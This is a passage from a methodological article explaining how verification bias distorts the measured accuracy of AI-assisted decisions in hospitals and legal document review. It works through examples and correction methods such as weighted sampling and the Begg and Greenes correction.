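The method also makes a more persuasive AI look more accurate. Suppose a new version of the software explains its flags so convincingly that staff act on all 950 false ones. Wrong decisions rise from 420 to 1,085, but the panel still finds only 105. The AI now appears never to raise a false flag, because the only flags that reach the panel are the 20 true ones that staff dismissed. If staff always followed the AI's advice, they would make 1,000 errors, but no cases would go to the panel and the hospital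 would report perfect accuracy.

Laboratory researchers call this method discrepancy analysis or discrepant analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one and use a third test to settle the disagreements. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference standard, notes that methodologists typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased.

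Some laboratories still retest only the samples on which two tests disagree. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for respiratory viruses. For four of the viruses, the researchers retested the samples with conflicting results, accepted the result that two of the three tests supported, and scored both original tests against this consensus. If both tests had missed a virus, the sample would have counted as a correct negative for both. However, the researchers did not treat the initial agreement between the tests as clinical truth.

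*Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, an early comparison of people with software, took a similar approach. Software read images of culture plates, and technologists read the plates themselves. A supervisor or laboratory director reviewed only the images on which they disagreed, and on some plates found bacteria that the technologist had missed. If the software and the technologist had both missed a colony, this review would not have found it.

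Disagreement-only review is probably more harmful in studies of AI advice than in comparisons of two laboratory tests. Two tests can both be wrong because of something in the sample, but one test's result does not influence the other's. A person who sees the AI's wrong answer may adopt it, and these studies are meant to measure that influence.

It is safer to investigate disagreements without rescoring the test. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, reports the results of further testing on discordant samples but does not use them to recalculate the test's sensitivity or specificity. Readers can therefore learn why the methods disagreed, while the main figures still compare every sample with the same standard.

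### Which way each rate moves

Real hospitals rarely confirm all of one group and none of another. A general rule covers the cases in between, provided researchers calculate the rate from confirmed cases only. It uses odds, here the number of errors divided by the number of correct decisions within the rate's denominator:

measured odds = true odds × (share of errors confirmed / share of correct decisions confirmed)

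In the example, the true odds of an omission error are 30 to 20, or 1.5. Suppose the hospital confirms every case that staff acted on and a tenth of the rest. It will confirm all 20 correct decisions but only about 3 of the 30 errors. The measured odds are then 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which gives an omission error rate of 13% instead of 60%.

For commission errors, the true odds are 285 to 665, or about 0.43. If the hospital confirms every flag that staff followed and half of those they dismissed, the measured odds double to about 0.86, and the measured rate is 46% instead of the true 30%.

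The direction of the bias depends on whether the error is acting or failing to act. Hospitals usually confirm a case more often when staff act on it, so omission errors and wrong overrides look rarer than they are, while commission errors and unaided false alarms look more common. Staff then seem too eager to act, even if their main fault is missing cases. If a hospital instead checked dismissed flags more often than followed ones, perhaps because it worried about overrides, the measured commission error rate would be too low and the wrong override rate too high.

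If errors and correct decisions are equally likely to be confirmed, the two shares cancel and the rate is unbiased. This can happen even when the hospital confirms far more flagged than unflagged cases. Suppose it confirms all 1,400 flagged cases and a random tenth of the 8,600 unflagged ones, regardless of what staff decided. It should find about five problems among the unflagged cases, three of which staff missed. The omission error rate is then still about 60%, though five cases give a very imprecise estimate. But the AI's sensitivity would appear to be 450 out of 455, or 99%, instead of 90%.

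*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives a similar example for a single test. Researchers give a test with a true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% to 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. If they confirm the disease status of everyone who tests positive but only 10% of those who test negative, the measured sensitivity rises to 98% and the measured specificity falls to 47%. The predictive values stay correct because each is calculated among people with the same test result, and the researchers chose whom to confirm based only on that result.

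That protection fails if the choice also depends on something else about the patient. Suppose the hospital confirms a dismissed flag only when the patient returns with symptoms. Of the 20 patients with a problem whose flags staff dismissed, 15 return, as do 60 of the 665 without a problem. The hospital finds a problem in 15 of the 75 dismissed flags it checks, or 20%. If it applied that figure to all 685 dismissals, it would estimate 137 wrong overrides, when there were actually 20. The measured commission error rate would be 285 out of 345, or 83%.

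De Groot and colleagues warn that even a small amount of missing information can bias an estimate if the missing cases are unusual enough. In the example, the hospital could confirm 9,970 of the 10,000 cases and still report an omission error rate of 0%, if the 30 unconfirmed cases were the omission errors. This is an extreme case, but omission errors are rare and hard to notice, so a few unconfirmed cases can include a large share of them.

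### Comparing staff with and without the AI

Researchers often want to know whether people decide better with an AI than without one. If the AI's flags lead to extra confirmation, verification bias doesn't cancel out in a comparison of the two groups, because only one group has the flags.

Suppose a second group of staff handles 10,000 similar cases without the AI and catches 400 of the 500 problems. Their true sensitivity is 80%, compared with 90% for staff who have the AI. In both groups, the hospital confirms all the cases that staff or the AI flagged, and no others. Without the AI, these are just the cases staff acted on, so their measured sensitivity is 100%. With the AI, they also include the true flags that staff overrode, so measured sensitivity is 95.7%. The AI appears to make staff worse at catching problems, although it helped them catch 50 more.

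Follow-up reduces this distortion but may not remove it. Suppose 40% of the problems that the hospital didn't confirm at the time later come to light in both groups:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that staff caught | 400 | 450 |
| Overridden problems confirmed because of a flag | None | 20 |
| Missed problems found in follow-up | 40 | 12 |
| Measured sensitivity | 90.9% | 93.4% |
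| True sensitivity | 80% | 90% |

The measured difference is 2.5 percentage points instead of 10. The extra tests make the staff with the AI look worse because they reveal mistakes that would have stayed hidden in the other group.

The bias can also favour the AI. If researchers count the problems confirmed in each group, they may credit the AI with the 20 problems that the extra tests found after staff overrode its flags. The AI's benefit would then appear to be 70 problems instead of 50. In ordinary use, where no study checks every flag, nobody would have acted on those 20.

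Random assignment makes the two groups of patients similar, but it doesn't prevent any of this, because researchers can still learn more about one group than the other. They can make the confirmation rules more equal by running the AI silently for the control group, as the Penda Health researchers did, and also sending the cases it flags for confirmation. Cases that neither the AI nor staff flagged would still be unconfirmed in both groups.

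### When different cases get different tests

In differential verification, researchers use a second reference standard, usually a cheaper or safer one, where the preferred test is impractical, so that no case is left unchecked. For example, they might biopsy the patients whom staff suspected of having the disease and follow up the rest by telephone. Every case then has a label, but a label based on a biopsy does not mean the same thing as one based on a phone call.

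Suppose the hospital gives a definitive test to the 820 patients on whom staff acted and phones the other 9,180. The calls reveal half of the remaining problems, 15 of the 30 omission errors and 10 of the 20 wrong overrides, and the hospital counts the rest as correct decisions. Its omission error rate is 15 out of 35, or 43%, and its sensitivity is 94.7%. The commission error rate hardly changes, because the wrong overrides that the calls miss add only 10 cases to the 950 false flags.

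An estimated omission error rate of 43% is much better than an estimate of 0%, but it is harder to recognise as wrong because no results are missing and the rate looks plausible.

De Groot and colleagues describe a real study with this design. It evaluated the elbow extension test, which doctors use to decide whether an injured elbow might be broken. The researchers planned to X-ray patients with a positive result and to phone those with a negative result after 7 to 10 days. Those phoned returned for an X-ray only if their answers raised concern. Otherwise the researchers assumed they had no significant fracture.

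However, 181 patients with a negative result had an X-ray, contrary to the plan. De Groot and colleagues used them to estimate what X-rays would have shown in everyone with a negative result. They assumed that these 181 patients were typical of that group. The corrected negative predictive value was lower than the published one and fell below the test's 97% target. If doctors had ordered the X-rays for patients they were worried about, the correction would make the test look worse than it is.

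Two reference standards can also define the same condition differently. In De Groot and colleagues' example of appendicitis, a pathologist examining a removed appendix can find even a few inflamed cells, whereas follow-up shows whether a patient recovered without surgery. A patient with mild inflammation may have appendicitis by the first standard but not by the second.

This can make it impossible for a decision to be counted as wrong. Suppose an AI flags a patient whose mild inflammation would have settled without treatment. If the surgeon follows the advice and operates, the pathologist finds inflammation and the decision counts as correct. If the surgeon dismisses the flag, the patient recovers and that decision also counts as correct. A study would find neither commission errors nor wrong overrides in such patients.

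De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard. For AI-assisted decisions, this shows the reader which test confirmed which rows of the table, but it can't supply the results of tests that weren't done. If everyone who had surgery has a pathology result and nobody else does, accuracy measured against pathology alone is biased in the same way as accuracy measured only on the cases that staff acted on.

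### From work-up bias to verification bias

Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in 1978, long before hospitals used AI. They called it work-up bias because a test result can influence which patients doctors investigate further. Begg and Greenes called it verification bias in 1983 and showed how to correct sensitivity and specificity under certain assumptions. It is also called referral bias.

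Alonzo illustrates how large the error can be with data from Iglesias-Garriz and colleagues, who studied 487 emergency patients with chest pain. All had stress echocardiography, an ultrasound of the heart under strain. Doctors ordered angiography, the reference standard for coronary artery disease, for 50 of the 80 patients with a positive result but only 28 of the 407 with a negative result.

Among the 78 patients who had angiography, the ultrasound test had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 65%. The Begg and Greenes correction changes these estimates to 24% and 94%, so the test may have found only about a quarter of the disease.

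The corrected figures may also be wrong. Angiography found disease in 15 of the 28 patients with a negative result, and the correction assumes that the disease was just as common in the other 379. If doctors chose those 28 because they looked especially ill, the true sensitivity is higher than 24%. The correction is therefore more useful for showing that the original 74% may be wrong than for replacing it.

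Verification bias was still common in published research decades after it was named. *Verification bias an underrecognized source of error* (2011) surveyed four radiology journals from November 2006 to October 2009. Of 776 articles that used sensitivity or specificity as an outcome, 211 (27%) had potential verification bias. The proportion ranged from 13.4% to 36.4% across the journals. Authors acknowledged the bias in only 17.1% of the affected articles.

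The survey counted designs that could produce the bias but did not estimate how far each result was from the truth. It is also too old to show how common such designs are in current studies of AI-assisted decisions. The bias can arise in more ways in those studies, because the AI's advice and the person's decision can each affect which cases get confirmed, whereas Begg and Greenes considered the effect of a single test result.

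### Reading the pattern off a published study

A reader can check for verification bias by dividing a study's cases into the four combinations of advice and decision, and asking how many cases the researchers confirmed in each. Suppose a study of the same 10,000 cases had confirmed every action and about a tenth of the dismissed flags:

| AI advice | Staff | Cases | Confirmed | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
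| Flag | Act | 715 | 715 | 430 |
| Flag | Do not act | 685 | 69 | 2 |
| Silence | Act | 105 | 105 | 20 |
| Silence | Do not act | 8,495 | 0 | Unknown |

The commission error and wrong override rates depend on the top two rows. The researchers confirmed all the followed flags but only 10% of the dismissed ones, so a commission error rate calculated from confirmed cases would be 285 out of 352, or 81%. Even without knowing that the true rate was 30%, a reader could tell from the table that 81% was too high. The omission error rate depends on the bottom two rows, and this study cannot measure it because of the zero in the last row.

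The reader then needs to know how the researchers chose the 69 dismissed flags. If they drew them at random, the table contains enough information to correct the commission error rate, but it may not if a doctor picked the ones that looked worrying. The reader also needs to know whether every row had the same reference standard, and whether any "confirmed" labels record only that the AI and staff agreed.

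Many articles don't give all four rows. In those articles, a sensitivity of nearly 100% in ordinary clinical use is a reason for suspicion, and so is a number of confirmed cases close to the number of actions or flags. If the methods section says that experts reviewed only discordant cases, the study can't support any claim about omission or commission errors.

Two sets of guidelines cover part of this check. QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) helps systematic reviewers judge the risk of bias in each study. The University of Bristol recommends the current version, QUADAS-3, which came out in February 2026. Reviewers first describe an ideal trial for their question and then draw a flow diagram of each study. They assess bias under four headings: participants, index test (the test under evaluation), target condition, and analysis.

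Under QUADAS-3, reviewers now judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving a single judgement for the study, as Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues explain in *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (2026). This change suits studies of AI-assisted decisions particularly well, because the same study can produce both a sound estimate and an unsound one. For example, the hospital that confirmed every case flagged by staff or the AI had a correct commission error rate but a meaningless omission error rate.

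An extension called QUADAS-C covers comparisons of people working with and without an AI. According to Kachmar and colleagues, it includes questions about how researchers allocated cases to the two conditions and whether those interpreting one test knew the results of the other. A reviewer should also compare how often the researchers confirmed cases in each condition. A version for AI, QUADAS-AI, has been in preparation since 2021, but Kachmar and colleagues found no final version in their September 2026 search.

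STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, is a checklist for authors. *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*, from the EQUATOR Network, includes items on how the researchers handled missing and indeterminate reference results, and whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the test result. Authors should also provide a diagram of how participants moved through the study.

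Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published STARD-AI, an extension of STARD for AI, in September 2025. The EQUATOR Network's guideline registry lists it as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It keeps STARD's core principles and, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, adds recommendations on reporting where the data came from, how people labelled them, and how the AI performed on outside data. Kachmar and colleagues add that authors should report how they turned the AI's output into a diagnostic decision.

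A study can follow such a checklist and still leave out what a reader needs to calculate omission and commission errors. STARD diagrams usually divide participants by the result of one test. If that test is the AI, the diagram shows how many flagged and unflagged cases the researchers confirmed, but not what staff decided about them. If it is the staff's final decision, the AI's advice is missing. Researchers would need to divide participants by both the AI's advice and the staff's decision, and report the number of confirmed cases and the reference standard for each of the four groups.

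## Checking a sample of the cases nobody flagged

In the example of 10,000 cases, all 30 omission errors are among the 8,495 unflagged cases. Confirming all 8,495 would be expensive, but the hospital can confirm a random sample and scale up the number of omission errors it finds to estimate the total.

To scale up the sample, the hospital weights each case by one divided by its chance of being picked, a method called inverse probability weighting. If the hospital picks one unflagged case in ten, each picked case counts ten times, for itself and nine others. Cases that the hospital always confirms, such as those that staff acted on, count once. Alonzo notes that researchers sometimes have to estimate these chances from the data. A hospital that draws its own random sample knows them exactly.

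A one-in-ten sample contains about 850 cases and, on average, 3 of the 30 problems. The hospital already knows about the 20 problems that the AI missed and staff caught, so its estimate is:

omission error rate = (3 × 10) / (3 × 10 + 20) = 60%

This is the true rate, but a sample could easily have contained one problem or six. An exact 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which after weighting gives 6 to 88 omission errors and a rate of about 24% to 81%. The same sample gives a much narrower interval for the AI's sensitivity, 81% to 94%, because the hospital has already confirmed 470 of the 500 problems.

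### When the sample contains no problems

The sample has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing all 30 problems. The estimated omission error rate would then be 0%, just as it was when the hospital checked no unflagged cases. But a random sample also gives an upper limit on the share of unflagged cases that contain a problem. If that share is p, the chance of finding no problems in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). For 850 cases, the limit is 0.35%, or about 30 of the 8,495 unflagged cases, so the hospital could not rule out an omission error rate of 60%.

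In the medical literature review *Prediction Models Versus Fibrosis-4 Index (FIB-4) for Advanced Fibrosis*, an author checked 500 records that an automated screen had excluded and found no eligible studies. The review reports a 95% interval of 0% to 0.8% for the share wrongly excluded. (The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.) If the screen had excluded 10,000 records, an error rate of 0.8% would mean 80 missed studies.

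Reporting only the estimate gives people a reason to check fewer cases. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that people who evaluate their own document searches have an incentive to take a small sample, because a small sample is less likely to include any documents they missed.

### Scoliosis screening in Shanghai

*Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real screening programme in which researchers checked a random sample of unflagged cases. They screened 5,026 students aged 9 to 15 for scoliosis, a curvature of the spine. Staff examined each student's back, and an AI system measured it with a 3D camera. After a second screening, 185 students were still positive on at least one of the two checks. X-rays of all 185 confirmed scoliosis in 160. The researchers also X-rayed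 a random 300 of the 4,841 students who had screened negative and found 2 more cases.

Counting only the X-rayed students, the screening found 160 of 162 cases, a sensitivity of 98.8%. But each of the 300 unflagged students in the sample stood for about 16 students, so the 2 missed cases represent about 32. Weighting for this lowers sensitivity to 160 out of about 192, or 83.2%, and raises specificity from 92.3% to 99.5%.

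The correction depends on just two cases found among the 300 students X-rayed. A third would have lowered the estimated sensitivity to 77%. The exact confidence interval for 2 cases in 300 implies between 4 and 116 missed cases among all the unflagged students, which gives a sensitivity between 58% and 98%.

The X-rays were also voluntary. If students with a family history of scoliosis were more willing to have one, the 300 would include too many cases, and the weighting would multiply the excess by 16. The accuracy figures are for staff and AI combined, so they don't give an omission error rate. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many students with scoliosis the AI passed but staff caught.

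### Checking high-scoring cases more often

Many AI systems give each case a score and flag those above a cutoff. An unflagged case just below the cutoff is usually more likely to involve a missed problem than one with a score near zero. A hospital can therefore divide the unflagged cases by score and check a larger share of the higher-scoring group, which is a form of stratified sampling.

Suppose 24 of the 30 missed problems are among the 850 unflagged cases with the highest scores. The hospital checks all 850, giving each a weight of 1, and one in ten of the other 7,645, giving each checked case a weight of 10. The table compares this plan with three others. The last column gives the standard error, the typical distance between the estimated number of missed problems and the true 30.

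| Unflagged cases checked | Number checked | Problems found on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten of all | 850 | 3 | 16 |
| 340 high-scoring and 510 others | 850 | 10 | 11 |
| Random sample of all | 1,615 | 6 | 11 |
| All 850 high-scoring and one in ten of the rest | 1,615 | 25 | 7 |

Stratifying gives 850 checks about the precision of 1,615 unstratified ones. Matching the last plan with an unstratified sample would take about 3,000 checks.

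The last plan mostly raises the lower limit of the interval. Suppose the hospital follows it and finds all 24 high-scoring problems and one low-scoring problem. It estimates 34 omission errors and a rate of 63%, with an interval from about 55% to 80%, compared with 24% to 81% from the unstratified sample of 850. The upper limit hardly changes because the hospital still checks only a tenth of the low-scoring cases.

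The benefit of stratifying also depends on how well the scores predict problems. If the 30 problems were spread evenly over all the scores, the last plan would have a standard error of about 16, so its extra 765 checks would achieve almost nothing. The estimate would still be right on average, because the weights come from the sampling plan, not from the scores.

Even the lowest-scoring group needs some checks. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, studied tuberculosis screening in Uganda, where an AI scored chest X-rays from 52,835 people between 0 and 1. The researchers tested sputum only from people above a cutoff, which they lowered in stages to 0.1. The 83% of people who scored below 0.1 had no sputum test, so the researchers had to assume how many would have tested positive. The estimated sensitivity of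 the 0.1 cutoff was 89.9% if they assumed 0.1%, a share based on another Ugandan study, and 74.5% if they assumed 0.3%. Testing a random sample of 3,000 low scorers would have given them some direct evidence, because the sample would contain about 3 positive people under the first assumption and about 9 under the second. This would have required less than half as many tests as the 7,239 they obtained from higher scorers.

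### How many cases to check, and when to choose them

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many missed problems the sample contains. With 3 missed problems, the standard error is more than half the estimate. To find 10, the hospital would have to check about 2,800 unflagged cases, and the standard error would still be about a quarter of the estimate. If there were only 3 missed problems in total, the hospital would have to check every unflagged case to find them all.

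In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) show that corrected estimates are unstable when checks of patients with negative tests find few cases of disease. In their invented example, 40 of 400 patients with a normal scan have a biopsy. The scan's corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of those biopsies find disease, 87% if one does, and 100% if none do. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which about 10% had the confirming test. Its estimate of the screening test's overall accuracy was about as precise as one from a study of 100 people who all had the confirming test.

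A hospital should therefore decide how many missed problems it needs to find and calculate from that how many cases to check. If it can't do that many checks in a month, it can combine results from several months, provided the AI and the way staff use it have not changed.

The best time to draw the sample is just after staff record their decisions and before anyone knows the outcome. If staff know beforehand which cases the hospital will check, they may examine those cases more carefully. If the hospital waits too long, a test may find a problem that developed after the decision.

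The hospital can also use later events to choose which cases to check, as long as it adjusts the weights. Suppose 10 of the 30 patients with a missed problem return with symptoms within a month, along with 90 of the other 8,465. The hospital checks all 100 returning patients and one in ten of the remaining 8,395. It finds 10 problems among the returning patients, each with a weight of 1, and about 2 among the rest, each with a weight of 10, which gives the correct total of 30. If it ignored the weights and applied the raw rate of 12 problems in 940 checks to all the unflagged cases, it would estimate 108.

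### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers use a similar check when they search for evidence. Each side in a lawsuit may have to search millions of files for documents relevant to the other's requests. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents by how relevant they seem, and reviewers read the highest-ranked ones. The reviewers' decisions also train the software. The reviewers stop when they are finding few relevant documents, and nobody reads the rest.

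In an elusion test, lawyers check a random sample of the unread documents to estimate recall, their word for sensitivity. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, a professional association in this field, explains part of the appeal. When relevant documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection has to be very large to give useful estimates.

According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field developed an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that stating the sample size would be more direct. A margin of 2 points also sounds smaller than it is, because 2% of four million unread documents is 80,000.

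A more serious problem is that the test covers only documents that nobody read. If the software puts forward a relevant document and a reviewer rejects it, that wrong override is outside the sample. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents:

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
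| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked not relevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

The elusion test uses only the last sample and assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes. It gives a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, the estimate is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

Real reviews have shown similar gaps. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, compared the two methods in an Irish lawsuit and called the elusion test's recall estimates "inconsistent and improbably high". In five comparisons that ACEDS quotes from the study, the elusion estimate was 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the other method's, with the largest gap being 91% against 55%. Both sources involve people with an interest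 in the question. Two of O'Halloran's co-authors developed a rival to the software whose maker recommended the elusion test, and the ACEDS article's author advises plaintiffs' lawyers.

The law firm Redgrave found a gap of the same size in 2026, in a review of 45,004 documents by a 24-person team. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the elusion test found no relevant documents in its sample, which gave an estimated recall of 100%. An expert then read 1,000 random documents from the whole collection without knowing how the team had classified them, and the estimate fell to 64%. Only 73 of the 1,000 were relevant, so the confidence interval is wide, roughly 52% to 75%, but even the upper end is far below 100%.

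A US court order, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), had already set out a better procedure, with the same three groups and sample sizes as the invented example. The order requires the parties to mix the 3,000 sampled documents. An expert then classifies them without knowing which group each came from or what earlier reviewers decided. To estimate recall, the parties use inverse probability weighting, multiplying the number of relevant documents in each sample by the size of the group and dividing by the size of the sample.

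Some lawyers define the elusion test more broadly. The law firm Sidley describes a version whose sample also includes documents that reviewers read and rejected. To interpret a reported elusion rate, readers therefore need to know which documents the sample came from.

### Who checks the sample, and with what test

Reviewers who know that a case comes from the unflagged group may expect to find nothing and read it less carefully. ACEDS lists this as one reason an elusion test can overestimate recall. A hospital can follow the court's example by mixing the 850 sampled cases with the 1,505 that staff or the AI flagged, and removing anything from the records that shows which group a case came from.

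Hiding the source of each case doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, and false alarms are especially damaging when almost every case in the sample is harmless. If a panel wrongly finds a problem in 1% of harmless cases, it will report about 8 false problems in the sample along with the 3 real ones. After weighting, the hospital would estimate about 115 omission errors instead of 30, and a rate of 85% instead of 60%. The hospital should check each apparent miss with a more reliable test where it can, although this won't find any problems that the panel overlooked.

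Sometimes the definitive test is too invasive for people who appear healthy. Cao and colleagues note that few school scoliosis studies use X-rays to confirm results, partly because of concern about radiation. One solution is to give the whole sample a safer test and offer the definitive test only to those who test positive. If the safer test detects 80% of problems, the hospital will estimate 24 omission errors on average instead of 30, and a rate of 55%.

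A panel can review the records of sampled cases without risk to the patients, but it can find only problems that left a trace in those records. The other option is follow-up. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* used later cancers as a partial substitute for testing women whom the AI had flagged but radiologists had not recalled.

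A hospital that relies on a safer test or a panel should also try it on some flagged cases that have had the definitive test, to learn what share of problems it misses. The hospital will probably underestimate the share missed among unflagged cases, because problems that neither the AI nor staff noticed are likely to be harder for another method to find too.

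## Correcting or bounding the rates when cases stay unchecked

Researchers often receive the data after doctors have decided whom to test, when it is too late to draw a random sample. If the completed tests are a fair guide to the missing ones, researchers can still estimate what the missing tests would have shown. If they aren't, or if nobody checked any cases in an important group, researchers may be able to give only a range.

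### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Researchers divide the cases by test result. Within each group, they calculate the share of verified cases that have the disease and apply that share to the unverified cases. They then add up the groups and recalculate sensitivity and specificity.

The invented study of Cronin and Vickers has 500 patients. The calculation runs as follows:

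| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsies that found disease | 50 (67%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Estimated number with disease, all patients | 67 | 50 |
| Estimated number without disease, all patients | 33 | 350 |

When only patients who had a biopsy are counted, the scan was positive in 50 of 55 patients with disease, a sensitivity of 91%, and normal in 35 of 60 without it, a specificity of 58%. The correction lowers sensitivity to 57% (67 of 117) and raises specificity to 91% (350 of 383).

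As a formula:

corrected sensitivity = (n₁ × d₁) / (n₁ × d₁ + n₀ × d₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of patients with abnormal and normal scans, and d₁ and d₀ are the shares of verified patients in each group who have the disease. Each biopsied patient with a normal scan stands for ten patients, as in a weighted one-in-ten sample. But here doctors and patients chose who had a biopsy for their own reasons, whereas a hospital drawing a sample would pick the one in ten at random.

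### Grouping by advice, decision and case

For AI-assisted decisions, researchers need to group cases by the person's decision as well as the AI's advice. Suppose the hospital with 10,000 cases checks all 105 cases in which staff acted without a flag, and 850 of the 8,495 in which there was no flag and staff did not act. It finds 20 problems in the first group and 3 in the second. If it combines the two groups because neither was flagged, it has 23 problems in 955 checked cases. Applying that rate to all 8,600 unflagged cases gives an estimate of 207 problems, when there were actually 50. If it estimates each group separately, it gets 20 problems in the first and about 30 in the second, for a total of 50.

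The same method corrects the commission error rate in the hospital that checked every followed flag but only 69 of the 685 dismissed ones. Two of the 69 contained a problem, so the method estimates 20 problems and 665 harmless cases among all 685. If the 69 were typical of the dismissed flags, the commission error rate falls from 81% to the true 30%.

The same correction can use more groups. In the IP1-PROSTAGRAM study of prostate cancer screening, each man had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test, and doctors advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, divided the 403 men with complete results into eight groups, one for each combination of results, and applied the correction within each group. This raised the estimated specificity of MRI from 51% to 79% and left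 its estimated sensitivity at 88%. In a study of AI-assisted decisions, the groups could combine the AI's advice, the person's decision and a recorded feature of the case, such as whether the patient had symptoms.

With many features, the groups become too small to use separately. Researchers can instead fit a regression model that predicts disease, or one that predicts verification. Alonzo recommends "doubly robust" estimates, which use both models and are approximately right in large samples if either model is correct.

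### Two conditions

The correction works only if every group contains some verified cases and, within each group, the chance of verification doesn't depend on whether the case contains a problem. Statisticians call data that meet the second condition "missing at random", although doctors may have deliberately chosen to verify some groups more than others.

The first condition fails when an unrecorded factor influences both the risk and the decision to check. A log may show that a radiologist dismissed a flag but not that she felt uneasy about it and ordered another test a week later. Dismissed flags with a test result are then more likely to be true than those without one. The same problem arises if staff saw a numerical risk score but the hospital stored only whether the AI raised a flag. Alonzo advises researchers to record every factor that may affect verification, which for these studies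 would include what the AI displayed and the reason for each test.

Leaving negative cases unchecked can make a test's sensitivity look higher than it is. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022) studied a test used on breast tumours in France, in which a doctor draws cells from a lump through a thin needle. Of the 771 tumours with a negative needle test, 139 had a tissue examination, which found 24 cancers (17%). Applying that share to the other 632 tumours adds 109 cancers and lowers the test's estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

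However, 472 of those 632 tumours had follow-up with breast imaging, planned for 18 months, and only one turned out to be cancer. A rate of 17% would have meant about 82 cancers. El Chamieh and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it suggests that tissue examinations went mainly to the women most likely to have cancer. Follow-up is a weaker standard and could have missed some cancers, but it is hard to believe that it missed 81 of 82. If the follow-up rate is roughly right, the sensitivity is about 97% after all, and the correction made the estimate worse.

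Including the woman's age and the tumour's size and grade on imaging in the model did not solve the problem. El Chamieh and colleagues still found a sensitivity of only 87%. Findings from physical examination also influenced who had tissue taken, but the researchers had no access to the clinical data.

The second condition usually fails for unflagged cases because nobody has a reason to test them. The correction then has no measured share of problems to apply to the untested cases.

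The estimated sensitivity of MRI in IP1-PROSTAGRAM appears stable but depends on a single biopsy. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, which Day and colleagues treat as enough for the method to apply. That biopsy evidently found no significant cancer, because the corrected total for all 403 men is only 18 cancers. If it had found one, the correction would have assigned cancer to all 221 men, and the estimated sensitivity would have been about 7% instead of 88%.

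That man had his biopsy because detection software had marked a lesion on his MRI scan, so he was not typical of his group. Researchers could also group the men by whether the software had marked a lesion. But he would then probably be in a group of his own, and the other 220 men would have no verified case to represent them. More specific groups make the first condition easier to meet but the second harder.

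### When checks find few missed problems

Even when both conditions hold, the estimate can depend on a handful of cases. Cronin and Vickers varied the number of diseased patients among the 40 biopsied after a normal scan and left everything else the same:

| Biopsies after a normal scan that found disease | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 of 40 | 57% |
| 3 of 40 | 69% |
| 1 of 40 | 87% |
| 0 of 40 | 100% |

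Chance alone could easily produce such differences. If 5 of 40 biopsies find disease, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 4% to 27%. Putting those limits into the formula gives a sensitivity from about 38% to 80%.

Cronin and Vickers also showed, using published research, that a corrected sensitivity is unstable when few missed cases have been found. In a study of 435 women, a test for human papillomavirus had a corrected sensitivity of 100% for cervical cancer. No missed cancers were found among the 122 women who had the confirming examination, but one would have lowered the corrected sensitivity to 70%. The estimate was more stable in a heart scan study of 14,273 patients, which found 32 missed cases. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

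Researchers often calculate confidence intervals for corrected estimates by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and repeating the calculation. Bootstrapping can't reveal the uncertainty when the data contain no missed cases, because every redrawn dataset will also contain none. In simulations by Cronin and Vickers in which 10% of people had the confirming test, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 77% of the time.

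Checking more people doesn't help if the checks are spread too unevenly across the test results. In another simulation, 60% of people had the confirming test, but almost none of those with low test results did, and the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. When only 10% of people were checked, but more evenly across the results, the intervals contained it 93% of the time.

### Multiple imputation and Bayesian correction

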